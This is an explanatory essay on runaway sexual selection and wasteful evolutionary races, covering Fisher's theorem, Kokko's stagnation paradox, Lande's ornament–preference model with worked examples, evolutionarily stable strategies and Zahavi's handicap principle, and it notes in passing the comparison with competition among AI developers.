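# Runaway sexual selection, wasteful evolutionary races, and how well they model races in AI

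## Relative success, population fitness and welfare

Sexual selection is the part of natural selection that works through competition for mates. Biologists since Darwin have used it to explain traits that seem to hinder survival, such as the peacock's train. In the twentieth century the geneticist R. A. Fisher added the idea of a runaway, in which an ornament (a trait that wins matings because it attracts the choosing sex) and the inherited preference for it reinforce each other, so that both can grow stronger over generations. Runaway sexual selection belongs to a larger group of evolutionary races, in which competitors put more and more into beating one another. Some ornaments may be attractive because they are a burden to the bearer. Hosts and parasites keep adapting to each other, a process called Red Queen dynamics, and forest trees grow tall trunks largely because their neighbours do.

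Biologists often describe the outcome of such races as waste. Popular works of behavioural economics use elk antlers to argue against the belief that free markets automatically promote the common good. People make similar comparisons in disputes over AI developers, the companies that compete to train the most capable AI models. Whether the comparison holds depends on what "wasteful" means, because an evolutionary race can fail to improve several different things.

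### A trait that wins and changes nothing

Suppose a bird hatches with a heritable tendency to fight harder for territory. It takes ground from its neighbours and raises more young, and the trait spreads until every bird has it. The amount of land and the number of birds have not changed, so the average territory is the same size as before, but each bird now fights harder for it.

*Relative fitness* is how many descendants a type leaves compared with its competitors in the same environment. The aggressive bird had high relative fitness while it was rare. *Population fitness* is how well a whole population grows, reproduces or persists, and the spread of aggression did not improve it. *Welfare* is how well individuals' lives go for them. It differs from both kinds of fitness, since a population can multiply quickly while its members live short and painful lives. Natural selection sorts types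 by relative fitness, and any effect on population fitness or welfare is a by-product that may be good or bad.

### Fisher's theorem and the deteriorating environment

Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection" of 1930 seemed to imply that selection never lowers fitness. It equates the rate at which fitness increases with the genetic variance in fitness, roughly the amount of inherited variation in reproductive success, and variance cannot be negative. Most biologists took "fitness" to mean the population's average, and many equated that average with the rate of population growth.

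*The stagnation paradox* (Kokko, 2021) shows that this reading leads to an absurd conclusion. Sharks, ginkgoes and bacteria already existed in the Triassic, more than 200 million years ago. If selection had been raising their growth rates ever since, their populations must have grown extraordinarily slowly then, which nobody believes. Hanna Kokko, an evolutionary biologist, calls the puzzle of how fitness can improve continually and also stand still the "stagnation paradox". In her view, several branches of biology have already solved it, largely without reading one another's work.

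Part of the solution is that Fisher meant his theorem to cover only the part of the change in average fitness that is due to selection, as the geneticist George Price showed. Price (1972) writes in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear* that selection always improves a species' fitness for the conditions of an instant earlier. Those conditions then change, partly because of selection, and average fitness is "about as likely to decrease under natural selection as to increase".

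Fisher assigned everything outside that portion to the environment, which he expected to get worse on the whole, a trend he called the "deterioration of the environment". His "environment" included competitors, and even the mix of genes within the species. Conditions improve for a type when inferior rivals spread and worsen when superior rivals spread. Inferior rivals seldom spread, so conditions for any given type tend to decline even if the climate and the food supply never change. The phrase suggests bad weather, though, and Kokko reports reviewers who objected that conditions might improve as often as they decline.

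### Kokko's worked example

In Kokko's numerical example, one million individuals of an older type compete with one million of a newer type that evolved from it, and the newer type is 70% fitter. She measures this by dividing each type's final number by its starting number and taking the difference between the logarithms of the two ratios, so a 70% advantage is a difference of ln 1.7. Very different population histories can produce the same 70% advantage.

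| What happens to the population | Older type, final number | Newer type, final number |
|---|---|---|
| Both types grow | 2,000,000 | 3,400,000 |
| Only the newer type grows | 1,000,000 | 1,700,000 |
| The total stays at two million | 740,740 | 1,259,260 |

In every row, the newer type grows from half of the population to 63%, or 1.7 individuals for each one of the older type. Only the bottom row fits a world with limited food and space. In that row the older type shrinks, though its numbers presumably held steady before the newer type appeared.

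If the contest continues with the same advantage and the total stays at two million, the odds in favour of the newer type multiply by 1.7 each round. The older type falls below 10,000 individuals after ten rounds and below one after 28. Once only the newer type remains, its two million individuals leave two million descendants, so its average fitness is 1, the same as the older type's when it lived alone.

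In the laboratory, the long-term evolution experiment has kept populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* evolving for more than 70,000 generations by transferring 1% of each population to fresh growth medium every day. Kokko points to the experimenters' statement that the evolved bacteria outnumber their ancestor when the two share a flask, but yield fewer cells than the ancestor when each has a flask to itself. Readers often overlook this and take the 70% gain in fitness by generation 20,000 to mean that the evolved bacteria grow 70% faster. The lower yield does not mean that the evolved bacteria grow poorly, because their cells are larger and a cell count at the end of a day does not measure growth rate. It does show that bacteria can win a competition without reaching higher numbers when grown alone.

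### The gain and the loss

Frank and Slatkin (1992), in *Fisher's Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, put Fisher's reasoning into an equation that Kokko adopts. In it, W is the average fitness of the older type and W′ that of the newer type. E is the environment when everyone is of the older type, and E′ is the environment when everyone is of the newer type. The bar (|) means "measured in".

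W′|E′ − W|E = (W′|E − W|E) + (W′|E′ − W′|E)

The left side is the total change in the population from before to after. On the right, the first bracket is the gain, which is how much better the newer type does than the older when both live in the old environment. Fisher's theorem covers only this part. The second bracket is the loss, which is the drop in the newer type's success once it lives among its own kind. In Kokko's example, if the total never changes, the older type has a fitness of 1 among its own kind, a rare newcomer has 1.7, and the newcomer's descendants have 1 once they are universal. The gain and the loss are both 0.7, so the total change is zero.

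Frank and Slatkin apply the split to clutch size, the number of eggs a bird lays. Birds with larger clutches tend to leave more descendants, and clutch size has a good deal of inherited variation, yet average clutches in the wild do not seem to grow. In a model they take from Cooke and colleagues, a bird's clutch size equals the eggs it produces per unit of territory times the size of its territory. Territory size equals the average share of land times the bird's aggressiveness relative to the average. If birds differ only in aggressiveness, selection raises aggressiveness, but average relative aggressiveness is always one, so average territory and clutch size do not change.

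Now suppose the birds differ in how many eggs they can raise per unit of land. The more efficient type spreads and the population grows. If it grows in proportion to efficiency, territories shrink by the same factor as the yield per unit of land rises, so there are more birds with the same average clutch. Average fitness stagnates in both versions of the model, but only the contest over aggressiveness brings the population no benefit. Stagnant average fitness is therefore not evidence of waste, because any successful adaptation in a crowded world produces it.

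Fieldwork has mostly measured the gain. In *Realization of ongoing evolutionary adaptation in the field*, Shaw, Geyer and colleagues (2026) studied three wild populations of partridge pea, an annual legume. They sowed the offspring of one year's plants in the same season and at the same site as a fresh batch of the parents' generation, so that differences between the two batches would reflect genes rather than the year. Genetic change had raised average fitness in all six comparisons, though differences in growing conditions between years generally had larger effects. Because both batches grew in the same surroundings, the experiment could not detect a loss that appears only after the improved type has filled the field.

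The evidence from animals is more mixed. *Genetic variance in fitness indicates rapid contemporary adaptive evolution in wild animals* (Bonnet, Morrissey, de Villemereuil and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 wild populations of birds and mammals and found genetic variance in fitness that was on average twice that of earlier estimates. *The quantitative genetics of fitness in a wild seabird* (Moiron, Charmantier and Bouwhuis, 2022) found effectively none in common terns, using 28 years of records on about 6,000 birds, though with high uncertainty. The cancelling loss is harder to demonstrate cleanly. *Adaptation to a novel family environment* describes an experiment on larvae that evolved without parental care. The results fit such a cancellation, but the experiment could not test whether the changes had a genetic basis.

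### What could count as population fitness

If average fitness stays around 1 whatever happens, it is a poor measure of how much a race harms a population. Biologists may instead use the number of offspring an individual can expect in its lifetime (R₀) or the growth rate of a lineage (r), but these measures give different answers. In a growing population, r is the better measure because an offspring born earlier makes up a larger share of the population, which is still small. Kokko credits Mylius and Diekmann with proving that the right choice depends on how the population's size is limited. R₀ is valid where crowding reduces everyone's lifetime number of offspring by the same factor, r is valid in some other situations, and in some cases neither works.

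Other candidates are the density a population reaches and how fast it recovers after a drought or a cull. A crash removes the crowding that hides the gains from adaptation, so adaptation might speed recovery. Kokko thinks this is probably often true of traits such as skill at finding food, but it fails for traits that benefit an individual only at the expense of others of its species. Migrant birds that arrive early get the best breeding sites, but good sites are limited, so a rush to arrive first doesn't improve the average site. If all the birds came later, they would presumably arrive in better condition and be safer from late cold spells. Kokko reasons that this is so but doesn't measure how much the rush harms the birds.

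### Why restraint does not last

Birds that would all do better by arriving later still arrive early because arriving early is an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, one that no rare alternative can displace once it is common. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) defines the term formally. Let E(I, J) be the average payoff, measured in reproductive success, to strategy I against an opponent that plays J. Then I is stable if, for every alternative J, either E(I, I) is greater than E(J, I), or the two are equal and E(I, J) is greater than E(J, J). In other words, a rare alternative must do worse than the common strategy against opponents who play the common strategy, or do equally well against them but worse against opponents who play the alternative. The definition does not require a stable strategy to be good for the population.

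Competition under natural selection may make either restrained or mutually harmful behaviour stable, depending on the payoffs. Maynard Smith and Price simulated 2,000 fights for each pairing of five fighting strategies, with 60 points for a win and a loss of 100 for a serious injury. "Hawk", which always fights dangerously, averaged −19.5 against its own kind. "Mouse", which flees at the first dangerous move, averaged 19.5 against Hawks, so it could invade a population of them. "Retaliator", which fights by convention unless provoked, averaged 29.0 against its own kind, and no other strategy did better against it. These results depended on a 10% chance that a dangerous move would cause serious injury. At 90%, striking first is the better strategy and Hawk becomes stable.

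### A test for wasteful races

Because stagnation is too common to be a sign of waste and stability is neutral on the matter, the charge of waste needs a stricter test. A *positional contest* is a competition in which the reward depends on doing more than rivals, and not on how much anyone does. A *wasteful race* is a positional contest that meets all of these conditions:

1. **Position.** The reward goes to whoever does more than the others.
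2. **Cost.** The effort uses up energy, time or material that the competitors could have put to another use.
3. **Common restraint.** All the competitors would do better if all of them did less.

Maynard Smith and Price describe a case that passes exactly, although they did not present it as one. Two animals that cannot injure each other contest a prize that adds v to the winner's fitness. Both lose fitness for every moment the contest lasts, and whoever gives up first loses the prize. If both gave up at once and chance decided, each would gain v/2 on average. But in such a population, an animal that held out a moment longer would win every time and lose almost no fitness by doing so. Holding out slightly longer than the others also does better at any other fixed level of persistence up to v, and beyond v an animal that gave up immediately would do better. In the stable outcome, persistence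 varies at random, and the probability density for a contestant willing to lose x is (1/v)·e^(−x/v). The average contest therefore reduces each animal's fitness by v/2. Together the two lose v, the full value of the prize, so their average net gain is zero.

When the reward is purely positional, the other two conditions imply that everyone would gain from common restraint, because equal cutbacks lower the costs and leave the ranking unchanged. The common restraint condition matters most when effort has a *spillover*, a benefit or harm that one competitor's effort brings to others. Two laboratories racing for a patent meet the conditions of position and cost, but their race may also produce a drug that both can build on. In that case, it is not obvious that both would gain from working more slowly.

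Common restraint is also the hardest condition to check, because competition tends to prevent it. The best evidence comes from cases where somebody imposes restraint from outside, as plant breeders did when they raised yields with shorter crops. In the clutch-size model, extra aggressiveness meets the condition if fighting reduces the birds' fitness at all. Raising more eggs per unit of land does not meet it, even though territories shrink as the efficient type spreads. If all the birds raised fewer eggs per unit of land, they would not all do better, because each would hold more ground but have the same clutch as before, and there would be fewer birds.

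### What the test leaves out

A race that passes the test for wastefulness leaves its competitors with less of something measurable, such as seeds, surviving young or speed of recovery. This is a loss of productivity or reproduction. Calling it a loss of welfare takes a further argument, and sometimes that argument supports the opposite conclusion.

In a species whose numbers hold steady, each breeding pair leaves two young that live to breed, so two die early if the pair has four young and eight die early if it has ten. A race that drains the parents' energy and cuts the brood from ten to four lowers reproductive output, but it also means six fewer early deaths per pair. Whether this is an improvement depends on what those short lives are like, which counting offspring can't tell us. The question hardly arises for wheat, because few people think a wheat plant's life can go well or badly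 for it.

Individuals can also suffer great harm while population fitness barely changes. Kokko notes that population growth usually depends more on how females fare than on how males do. Males may therefore injure and starve themselves in contests over mates with little effect on the number of young in the next generation.

The test also covers only the effects on competitors. Suppose the shops in a town stay open later and later to draw customers from each other, while the town buys no more than before. The extra hours use up staff time and electricity, and every shop would earn more if they all closed earlier. Their race meets every condition of the test, but customers are better off because they can shop when it suits them.

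## How a preference and an ornament grow together in Fisher's runaway

In Fisher's runaway, the taste of the choosing sex evolves along with the trait it rewards, whereas customers' tastes in the late-opening race don't change however long the shops stay open.

People use the word "runaway" for two claims. The weaker claim, which biologists call the *Fisher process*, is that mate choice links the genes for an ornament to the genes for preferring it, so when the ornament evolves, the preference evolves with it. The stronger claim, which is the only runaway in the strict sense, is that under some conditions the ornament and the preference then grow faster and faster.

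### Fisher's argument

Darwin held that female choice had shaped male ornaments, but he took the females' tastes as given. Fisher argued in a 1915 article, and at greater length in a 1930 book, that tastes evolve just as organs do. He therefore looked for the advantage a taste could give the animal that has it.

Fisher's argument starts with a useful preference. Suppose cocks with slightly longer tails fly better, even if only by a very small amount. A hen that prefers them has sons that fly better and survive more often, so her preference spreads along with the longer tails.

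Once many hens share the preference, a long-tailed cock both flies better and wins more mates. This gives a choosy hen a second reproductive advantage, since her sons inherit the tail that other hens want. Her daughters tend to inherit her preference.

Tails then grow past the length that is best for flying. Any further growth harms the cock's survival, but longer tails still spread as long as the extra matings more than make up for the harm. While longer tails have a net advantage, so does a stronger preference for them, because the choosiest hens have the longest-tailed sons. Fisher concluded that the tail and the preference would advance together "with ever-increasing speed". If nothing checked the process, its speed would be proportional to the development already reached, so growth would be exponential.

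Fisher named two checks on the runaway. Long tails may eventually kill so many cocks that the deaths balance the extra matings, and then both the tail and the preference stop growing. The deaths may also leave so few cocks alive at breeding time that even plain ones find plenty of mates, which reduces the reward for being attractive. Either way, he expected the standstill to last far longer than the growth before it. Most living species would therefore have finished their runaways long ago, and extravagant plumage would have evolved in "sudden spurts of change".

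The argument also requires preferred males to leave many more young than others. This is easy to see in polygamous species, where one male can mate with many females, but many ornamented birds form pairs. Fisher suggested that preferred males in those species gain by mating earlier, before some of them die during the breeding season, and by being the first choice of widowed hens. These gains are smaller, so models of monogamous species allow ornaments to depart much less from what is best for survival.

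Fisher's book contains no equations for the runaway, but he worked some out in letters to the physicist Charles Galton Darwin. In *Fisher's lost model of runaway sexual selection*, Henshaw and Jones (2020) corrected inconsistencies in his equations and solved them numerically. In the model, the ornament and the preference grow until selection has used up the inherited variation, grow exponentially, or grow faster than exponentially, depending on the starting values.

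### Why choosy mothers pass on both traits

Fisher's argument depends on genes for the ornament and genes for the preference occurring in the same animals. Mark Kirkpatrick showed in 1982 how this happens in a model with just one gene for each. *On the logic of Fisherian sexual selection* (Veller, Muralidhar and Haig, 2020) studies a version for animals that carry two copies of each gene, as birds and mammals do.

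Choosy females mate with ornamented males more often than other females do, so a male with an ornament is more likely than average to have had a choosy mother and to carry her preference gene without acting on it. When a choosy female picks him, her preference gene is likely to be helping a copy of itself that he carries. Over further generations, the shuffling of genes also brings the genes for the ornament and the preference together on the chromosomes that a single parent passes on. When Veller and colleagues removed this second association from their simulations, the preference still spread, but more slowly.

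Their example also shows why the preference has to be fairly common at the start. A male with one copy of the ornament gene is 10% less likely to survive to mate. Females with two copies of the preference gene are three times as likely to mate with a given male who has two copies of the ornament gene as with a given plain male. The preference is weaker if either the female or the male has only one copy.

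If the preference gene has a frequency of 25%, a rare male with one ornament gene is, averaged over all females, 1.164 times as attractive as a plain male. Multiplying this by his 90% chance of survival gives a relative fitness of about 1.05, so the ornament spreads. If the preference gene has a frequency of 15%, he is only 1.097 times as attractive and his relative fitness is about 0.99, so the ornament dies out.

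The preference spreads only a little this way. The ornament gene soon reaches every male, and the preference stops spreading because females no longer have both plain and ornamented males to choose between. If mutation keeps producing plain males, at a rate of 1% per generation in the example, the preference can go on spreading until every female has it.

A two-gene model can't produce a runaway in the strict sense, because an ornament that is either present or absent can't keep growing. A runaway requires an ornament and a preference that vary by degrees, as height does, under the influence of many genes.

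### Lande's model

The evolutionary geneticist Russell Lande provided such a model in *Models of speciation by sexual selection on polygenic traits* (1981). He considers a polygamous species in which males contribute only genes to their young. Every surviving female mates, and her choice of mate does not affect her own survival or the number of her young, so selection does not act directly on the preference.

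Let z be the average size of the males' ornament, measured from the size that is best for survival, and let y be the average strength of the females' preference for large ornaments. Let β be the net selection on males, which is the advantage that a larger ornament brings in mating minus the disadvantage it brings in survival. In each generation the averages change as follows:

Δz = ½Gβ

Δy = ½Bβ

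G is the heritable variance of the ornament, the part of the variation among males that they can pass on. If males differed only because some had eaten better, G would be zero and selection would not change the next generation's ornaments. B is the covariance between ornament and preference, which measures how strongly genes for larger ornaments tend to occur with genes for stronger preferences. The ½ appears because only males show the ornament, so selection acts only on fathers.

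The second equation expresses Fisher's central idea. Nothing directly rewards a stronger preference, but the preference still changes whenever selection changes the ornament, as long as B is not zero. For each unit the ornament grows, the preference grows by B/G units.

Both traits stop changing when β is zero, which happens when the mating advantage of a larger ornament exactly offsets the reduction in survival. This can happen at any ornament size if the preference is strong enough to hold the ornament there. The resting points form a line, called the *line of equilibria*, on a plot with z on the horizontal axis and y on the vertical axis. No point on the line is better than another in the model, so chance can move a population along it, and two separated populations of one species can end up with different ornaments.

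What happens when chance moves a population off the line depends on how steep the line is. Suppose that β = y − sz, where s is the strength of natural selection against large ornaments. The line of equilibria is then y = sz, and its slope is s. When the two averages change, β changes by

Δβ = Δy − sΔz = ½(B − sG)β

If B/G is less than s, β shrinks each generation and the population returns to the line. If B/G is greater than s, β grows and the population moves away from the line at increasing speed. A larger ornament harms survival more, while a stronger preference increases the ornament's mating advantage. In a runaway, the preference strengthens enough with each increase in the ornament that the mating advantage grows faster than the harm to survival.

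The slope also depends on how females choose. The formula above describes an *open-ended* preference, under which a larger ornament is always more attractive. Lande and Arnold (1985), in *Evolution of Mating Preference and Sexual Dimorphism*, also consider *absolute* preferences, in which each female has a favourite size. The line's slope is then always greater than 1, so a runaway can happen only if the average favourite size grows by more than one unit for each unit the ornament grows. That would require females to differ a great deal in their inherited tastes.

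Genes that lengthen a cock's tail usually lengthen a hen's tail too, and a long tail is of no use to her. Lande and Arnold found that the resulting selection on hens slows a runaway but changes neither the line of equilibria nor the condition for leaving it, as long as the preference genes do not themselves affect the tail.

### A worked example

Let G = 0.5 and β = y − 0.2z, so the line of equilibria has a slope of 0.2. A population rests on the line with an average ornament z of 1 and an average preference y of 0.2. The average preference then rises by chance to 0.21, so β becomes 0.01.

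Suppose first that B = 0.05, so B/G is 0.1, which is below the slope. In each generation β changes by a fraction ½(0.05 − 0.2 × 0.5) = −0.025 of its value, so it shrinks by 2.5%. The ornament grows a little and settles at 1.1 with a preference of 0.22, a point that is again on the line.

Now let B = 0.15, so that B/G is 0.3. Then β grows by 2.5% per generation and doubles in about 28 generations. The table follows both populations. The last column compares the survival of a male with the runaway population's average ornament to that of a male with the best size. It assumes, as Lande does, that survival falls off along a bell-shaped curve on either side of the best size.

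| Generation | Ornament if B = 0.05 | Ornament if B = 0.15 | Preference if B = 0.15 | β if B = 0.15 | Relative survival if B = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 90% |
| 28 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 89% |
| 56 | 1.08 | 1.3 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 84% |
| 84 | 1.09 | 1.7 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 75% |
| 112 | 1.09 | 2.5 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 54% |
| 140 | 1.10 | 4.1 | 1.13 | 0.32 | 19% |

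For the first 28 generations an observer could hardly tell the two populations apart. More than three quarters of the runaway's growth comes in the last 56 generations. The runaway never stops in this model because G and B stay constant and the survival cost never catches up. In a real population, one of Fisher's checks would stop it, or selection would use up the inherited variation.

The equations work equally well in the other direction. If chance had lowered the preference to 0.19, the ornament would have shrunk at the same accelerating rate, and by generation 112 it would have been smaller than the size best for survival. So the theory predicts reduced ornaments as often as exaggerated ones. In *Signaling efficacy drives the evolution of larger sexual ornaments by sexual selection* (2013), Tazzyman, Iwasa and Pomiankowski looked for reduced ornaments in 148 articles on mate choice covering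 97 species. Some ornaments, such as courtship calls, can hardly be reduced below what survival favours, because the best amount for survival is none. But among 40 species in which females chose by body parts such as fins or tails, 34 showed a clear preference for larger ones. Tazzyman and colleagues attribute this to females seeing large ornaments more easily, especially from a distance. In their model, the imbalance could not be wholly due to large ornaments, or preferences for them, reducing fitness less than small ones.

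The example also meets the test for a wasteful race, at least for the males. Every female mates whatever the males look like, so the number of matings is fixed, and a male can gain matings only by being more attractive than others. A larger ornament makes him less likely to survive. If every male's ornament were smaller by the same amount, females with open-ended preferences would still rank the males in the same order, and more males would live to mate.

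The same is true of the stable population, whose males permanently keep an ornament of 1.1 and survive 89% as often as males whose ornament is the best size for survival. A race of this kind can therefore be wasteful without running away, although a runaway can make the waste far greater.

### When choosing has a cost

Lande's assumption that choice is free drew criticism early on, because a female who compares males spends time and energy she could have used for something else. In the example, a cost of choosing c adds a force of −cy on the preference, so selection acts against females with strong preferences. The population can now rest only where selection on the preference and selection on the ornament are both zero. Selection on the preference is zero only when y = 0, and selection on the ornament is then zero only when z = 0. Even a small cost therefore reduces the line of equilibria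 to a single point, at which females do not choose and males have no ornament.

By itself, this process could not explain lasting ornaments wherever choosing lowers a female's fitness. Pomiankowski, Iwasa and Nee proposed in 1991 that ornaments can last because mutation tends to damage elaborate traits more often than it improves them. If mutation keeps pulling the average ornament down, the ornament can stay the same size only if selection keeps pushing it up by the same amount, so β must remain above zero. A positive β also pushes the preference up through B, and this push can balance the selection against choosing. The preference can then last, because mutation keeps producing males that females benefit from avoiding.

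A runaway can also happen when choice is costly, though less easily. Suppose the heritable variance of the preference, H, is 0.5, the same as the ornament's. The population leaves the resting point only if B exceeds 0.2G + cH. With B = 0.15, c must be below 0.1, and with B = 0.05, no positive cost permits a runaway. Hall, Kirkpatrick and West reached the same general conclusion in 2000 with broader assumptions about genetics and mate choice. In their models, direct selection on the preference makes a runaway less likely, but it remains possible if females with stronger preferences end up with much more ornamented mates. Open-ended preferences were the most prone to it.

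A population that leaves the resting point can reverse direction. If c is 0.05 in the example, the ornament first grows because of the preference. The cost of choosing then weakens the preference until it can no longer sustain the ornament's size, and both shrink past zero before growing again. Each full swing takes about 275 generations and is larger than the last.

With other assumptions about natural selection, the swings can settle into a steady cycle. Pomiankowski and Iwasa (1998) modelled several preferences at once in *Runaway ornament diversity caused by Fisherian sexual selection*. The preferences reached a stable level when the benefits of choice were large enough relative to the fitness lost by choosing. Otherwise they cycled, and closely related populations at different points of a cycle could look very different. The theory is therefore compatible with the loss of an ornament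 as well as with an elaborate one.

Mead and Arnold (2004), in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*, reviewed 20 models built on Lande's framework and found that all of them allow both stable and unstable outcomes, even those in which ornaments indicate that a male has good genes. The good-genes idea is close to the handicap principle, which holds that a signal is honest because it burdens the signaller. Mead and Arnold argue that mate choice will link ornament and preference whatever else the ornament indicates, so they consider it a mistake to present good genes and Fisher's process as rival explanations, as textbooks often do. They also suspect that stable outcomes are the most common in nature, since a runaway needs more extreme genetic values.

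### Preferences that depend on company

All these models treat a female's preference as something she inherits. In many species, it also depends on the males she has met. Female field crickets of the species *Teleogryllus oceanicus*, for example, become choosier after hearing more attractive songs. *Runaway sexual selection without genetic correlations* (Bailey and Moore, 2012) added this effect to the standard model through a coefficient, Ψ (psi), which measures how much a female's preference rises when the ornaments around her grow by one unit. Ψ is negative if experience makes females less choosy.

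The average preference now has two reasons to change. As before, it changes by ½Bβ through inheritance. It also changes by Ψ times the change in the ornament, because the next generation of females grows up among different males:

Δy = ½Bβ + ½ΨGβ

For each unit of growth in the ornament, the preference grows by B/G + Ψ, and a runaway occurs if this sum exceeds the slope of the line. In the worked example, a population with no genetic covariance but with Ψ = 0.3 would run away just as fast as the population with B = 0.15 did. The social effect can also start the process. If a slightly larger ornament helps males survive, it spreads, and females that grow up among such males prefer larger ornaments before any genetic link has formed.

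Socially acquired preferences would be easier to undo than inherited ones. If breeders replaced the ornamented males with plain ones, the socially acquired part of the preference would disappear within a generation, but the inherited part would remain. The model also weakens a common test of Fisher's idea. If a runaway does not need a genetic covariance, failing to find one rules out only the route that Fisher described. Ψ has usually been large when measured in other kinds of social interaction, but the argument holds only if Ψ is positive and larger than the slope of the line for the ornament in question.

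### What the experiments show

Researchers can test for a genetic link between ornament and preference in two ways. They can select males with larger or smaller ornaments for several generations, without selecting females for their preferences, and then check whether those preferences have shifted too. Or they can compare brothers with sisters to see whether families with highly ornamented sons also have choosy daughters.

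Stalk-eyed flies have eyes at the ends of long stalks, and females usually prefer males with widely spaced eyes. Tazzyman and colleagues report that when researchers bred from males with short eye-stalks, the females of those lines came to prefer short ones. Lande's second equation predicts this result, which shows that the link also holds when the ornament shrinks. Houde applied the same design to guppies in 1994, selecting males for their colour patterns and then testing the females' mating preferences. Mead and Arnold list both experiments among the studies that bear on the covariance, along with studies of fruit flies, crickets and sticklebacks.

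Bakker (1993) studied families of three-spined sticklebacks, whose males turn red in the breeding season, and measured the redness of 103 sons and the preferences of 61 daughters. According to the online textbook Frozen Evolution, each daughter could choose between two males, and the share of time she spent near the redder one measured her preference. Families with redder sons tended to have daughters with a stronger preference for red. The sons and daughters grew up apart, so the daughters could not have learned the preference from their brothers.

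Other species show no link, or a weaker one than the theory predicts. Bailey and Moore give jungle fowl, collared flycatchers and the fruit fly *Drosophila montana* as examples. Greenfield and colleagues concluded from a 2014 meta-analysis that genetic correlations between ornament and preference are rare and generally weak.

We should expect weak correlations from the way mates are chosen. Kirkpatrick and Barton estimated in 1997 that the genetic correlation is roughly half the correlation between females' preferences and their mates' ornaments, multiplied by the square roots of the two traits' heritabilities. A trait's heritability is the share of its variation that comes from genes. By this estimate, the genetic correlation cannot exceed 0.5. If both heritabilities are 0.4 and the correlation between mates is 0.3, it is ½ × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.06.

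Roff and Fairbairn (2014), in *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating*, tested this estimate by simulating populations of 10,000 animals, with 100 genes for the ornament and another 100 for the preference. The estimate was too low, but the simulated correlations were still generally below 0.2, mainly because females see few males. Lande's model lets each female choose from the whole population, but in a survey of 20 species, females inspected an average of 4.5 males before mating, and peahens inspected only three. A female with extreme tastes who sees three males will usually have to accept an ordinary one. In the basic version of the simulation, the correlation could reach at most 0.2 when females inspected up to five males and 0.4 when they inspected up to 20.

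In the worked example, if ornament and preference both have a heritable variance of 0.5, a runaway needs B to exceed 0.1, which is a genetic correlation of 0.2. Most of the simulated populations would fall short of that. But the threshold depends on how strongly natural selection acts against the ornament. If the slope were 0.05 instead of 0.2, the threshold correlation would be 0.05, and with a correlation of 0.1, β would double in about 56 generations. A weak correlation therefore slows a runaway but does not always prevent one. Roff and Fairbairn conclude that rapid joint evolution of ornament and preference is unlikely in natural populations. They think it most likely in species that mate at leks, display grounds where males gather and females can compare them.

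The selection experiments and family studies support the Fisher process in a handful of species, but none demonstrates a runaway. To demonstrate one, researchers would have to measure B, G and the slope of the line of equilibria in the same population, or watch an ornament and a preference accelerate together over many generations. A correlation between brothers' ornaments and sisters' tastes provides only part of the data for the first option. Mead and Arnold found in 2004 that nobody had measured how strongly selection acts on preferences, or whether the variances and covariances of ornaments and preferences stay constant over time, as most models assume.

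Fisher expected the growth to be brief and the standstill after it to be long, which could explain why nobody has observed a runaway under way. This explanation fits poorly with the weak correlations, which imply slow growth that should be easier to observe. It also makes the theory hard to test on living species, because an elaborate ornament at a standstill could be the end of a runaway, a point that a stable population reached gradually, or one stage of a very long cycle.

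## Whether ornaments are costly, and why they would be

Lande's model assumes that a large ornament makes a male less likely to survive. The 89% survival of the stable males in the worked example follows from that assumption and was not measured in real animals. The claim that runaway selection is wasteful also depends on the assumption, because a contest that uses up nothing does not meet the cost condition for a wasteful race.

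Biologists who call ornaments costly often treat three claims as one. The simplest is that an ornament lowers its bearer's chance of surviving. The second is that this harm is a side effect of female preference. Females prefer long tails, which happen to be heavy, and long-tailed males still leave more young because they mate more often. Darwin and Fisher both held this view. The strongest claim is that the harm makes the ornament reliable evidence of a male's quality, because females can trust only a display that a low-quality male could not sustain.

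Suppose a mutation halves the weight of a long tail without changing how it looks. If the tail's burden is a side effect, males with the lighter tail survive better and win as many mates, so the mutation spreads and nothing else changes. If the burden is what shows that a male is strong, the lighter tail may let weak males pass for strong ones, and females who choose by tails begin to choose badly. Both views predict that long tails are a burden, so finding that they are does not decide between the two.

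### The handicap principle

In *Mate Selection* (1975), the Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi suggests that ornaments handicap the males that bear them, and that females benefit because the handicap tests a mate's quality. He was trying to explain why females should believe an ornament. Any male gains by looking fit, so unfit males ought to grow fine ornaments too, and females ought to stop paying attention. Zahavi's answer was that a male with a large ornament has survived a test that kills many less fit males.

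Suppose there are 100 males of good quality and 100 of poor quality. If none of them has a long tail, 80 good males and 60 poor ones survive to breed, so 57% of the survivors are good. If all of them have long tails, 60 good males and 20 poor ones survive, so 75% of the survivors are good. A female who picks a long-tailed male therefore gets a better mate on average.

But her sons inherit the tail as well as the quality. If sons take entirely after their fathers, 50% of the long-tailed male's sons survive, compared with 71% of a plain male's. Her daughters inherit the quality without the tail, and 75% of them survive instead of 71%. In this example, the gain through daughters does not make up for the loss through sons.

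The biologist John Maynard Smith raised this objection early on. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) describes three early models of Zahavi's argument, including one in which daughters did not inherit the ornament, and none supported it. Choosy females could still do well in such models if many other females shared their taste, but that advantage comes from Fisher's process, not from testing males' quality. Richard Dawkins objected that if selection favoured traits because they were a burden, males with one leg and one eye should have evolved.

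Zahavi stood by his view and later argued that signals carry extra costs whose purpose is to guarantee honesty, that the waste itself provides the guarantee, and that signals evolve under a special "signal selection", which favours waste where ordinary selection favours efficiency. Penn and Számadó reply that he never explained how signal selection works. They also find the reasoning circular, since costly signals are supposed to evolve because they are reliable, and reliable signals because they are costly. If the extra cost does win mates by convincing females, it is an investment rather than a waste.

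### What Grafen's model supports

In a 1977 letter, Zahavi had suggested instead that males may adjust their ornaments to their condition, and that an ornament of the same size may cost a strong male less than a weak one. In that case, he wrote, the ornament could work at very small cost.

Alan Grafen modelled this mathematically in 1990. In his model, each male has a quality that females cannot see, so they judge him by how much he advertises. More advertising brings more matings but lowers survival, and it lowers a weak male's survival more than a strong male's. Every male does best to advertise up to the point where a little more would lose him as much through death as it gains him in matings. Weak males reach that point sooner, so strong males advertise more, and females are right to take a bigger advertisement as a sign of a better male. A weak male could grow a strong male's ornament,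 but the harm to his survival would outweigh the extra matings.

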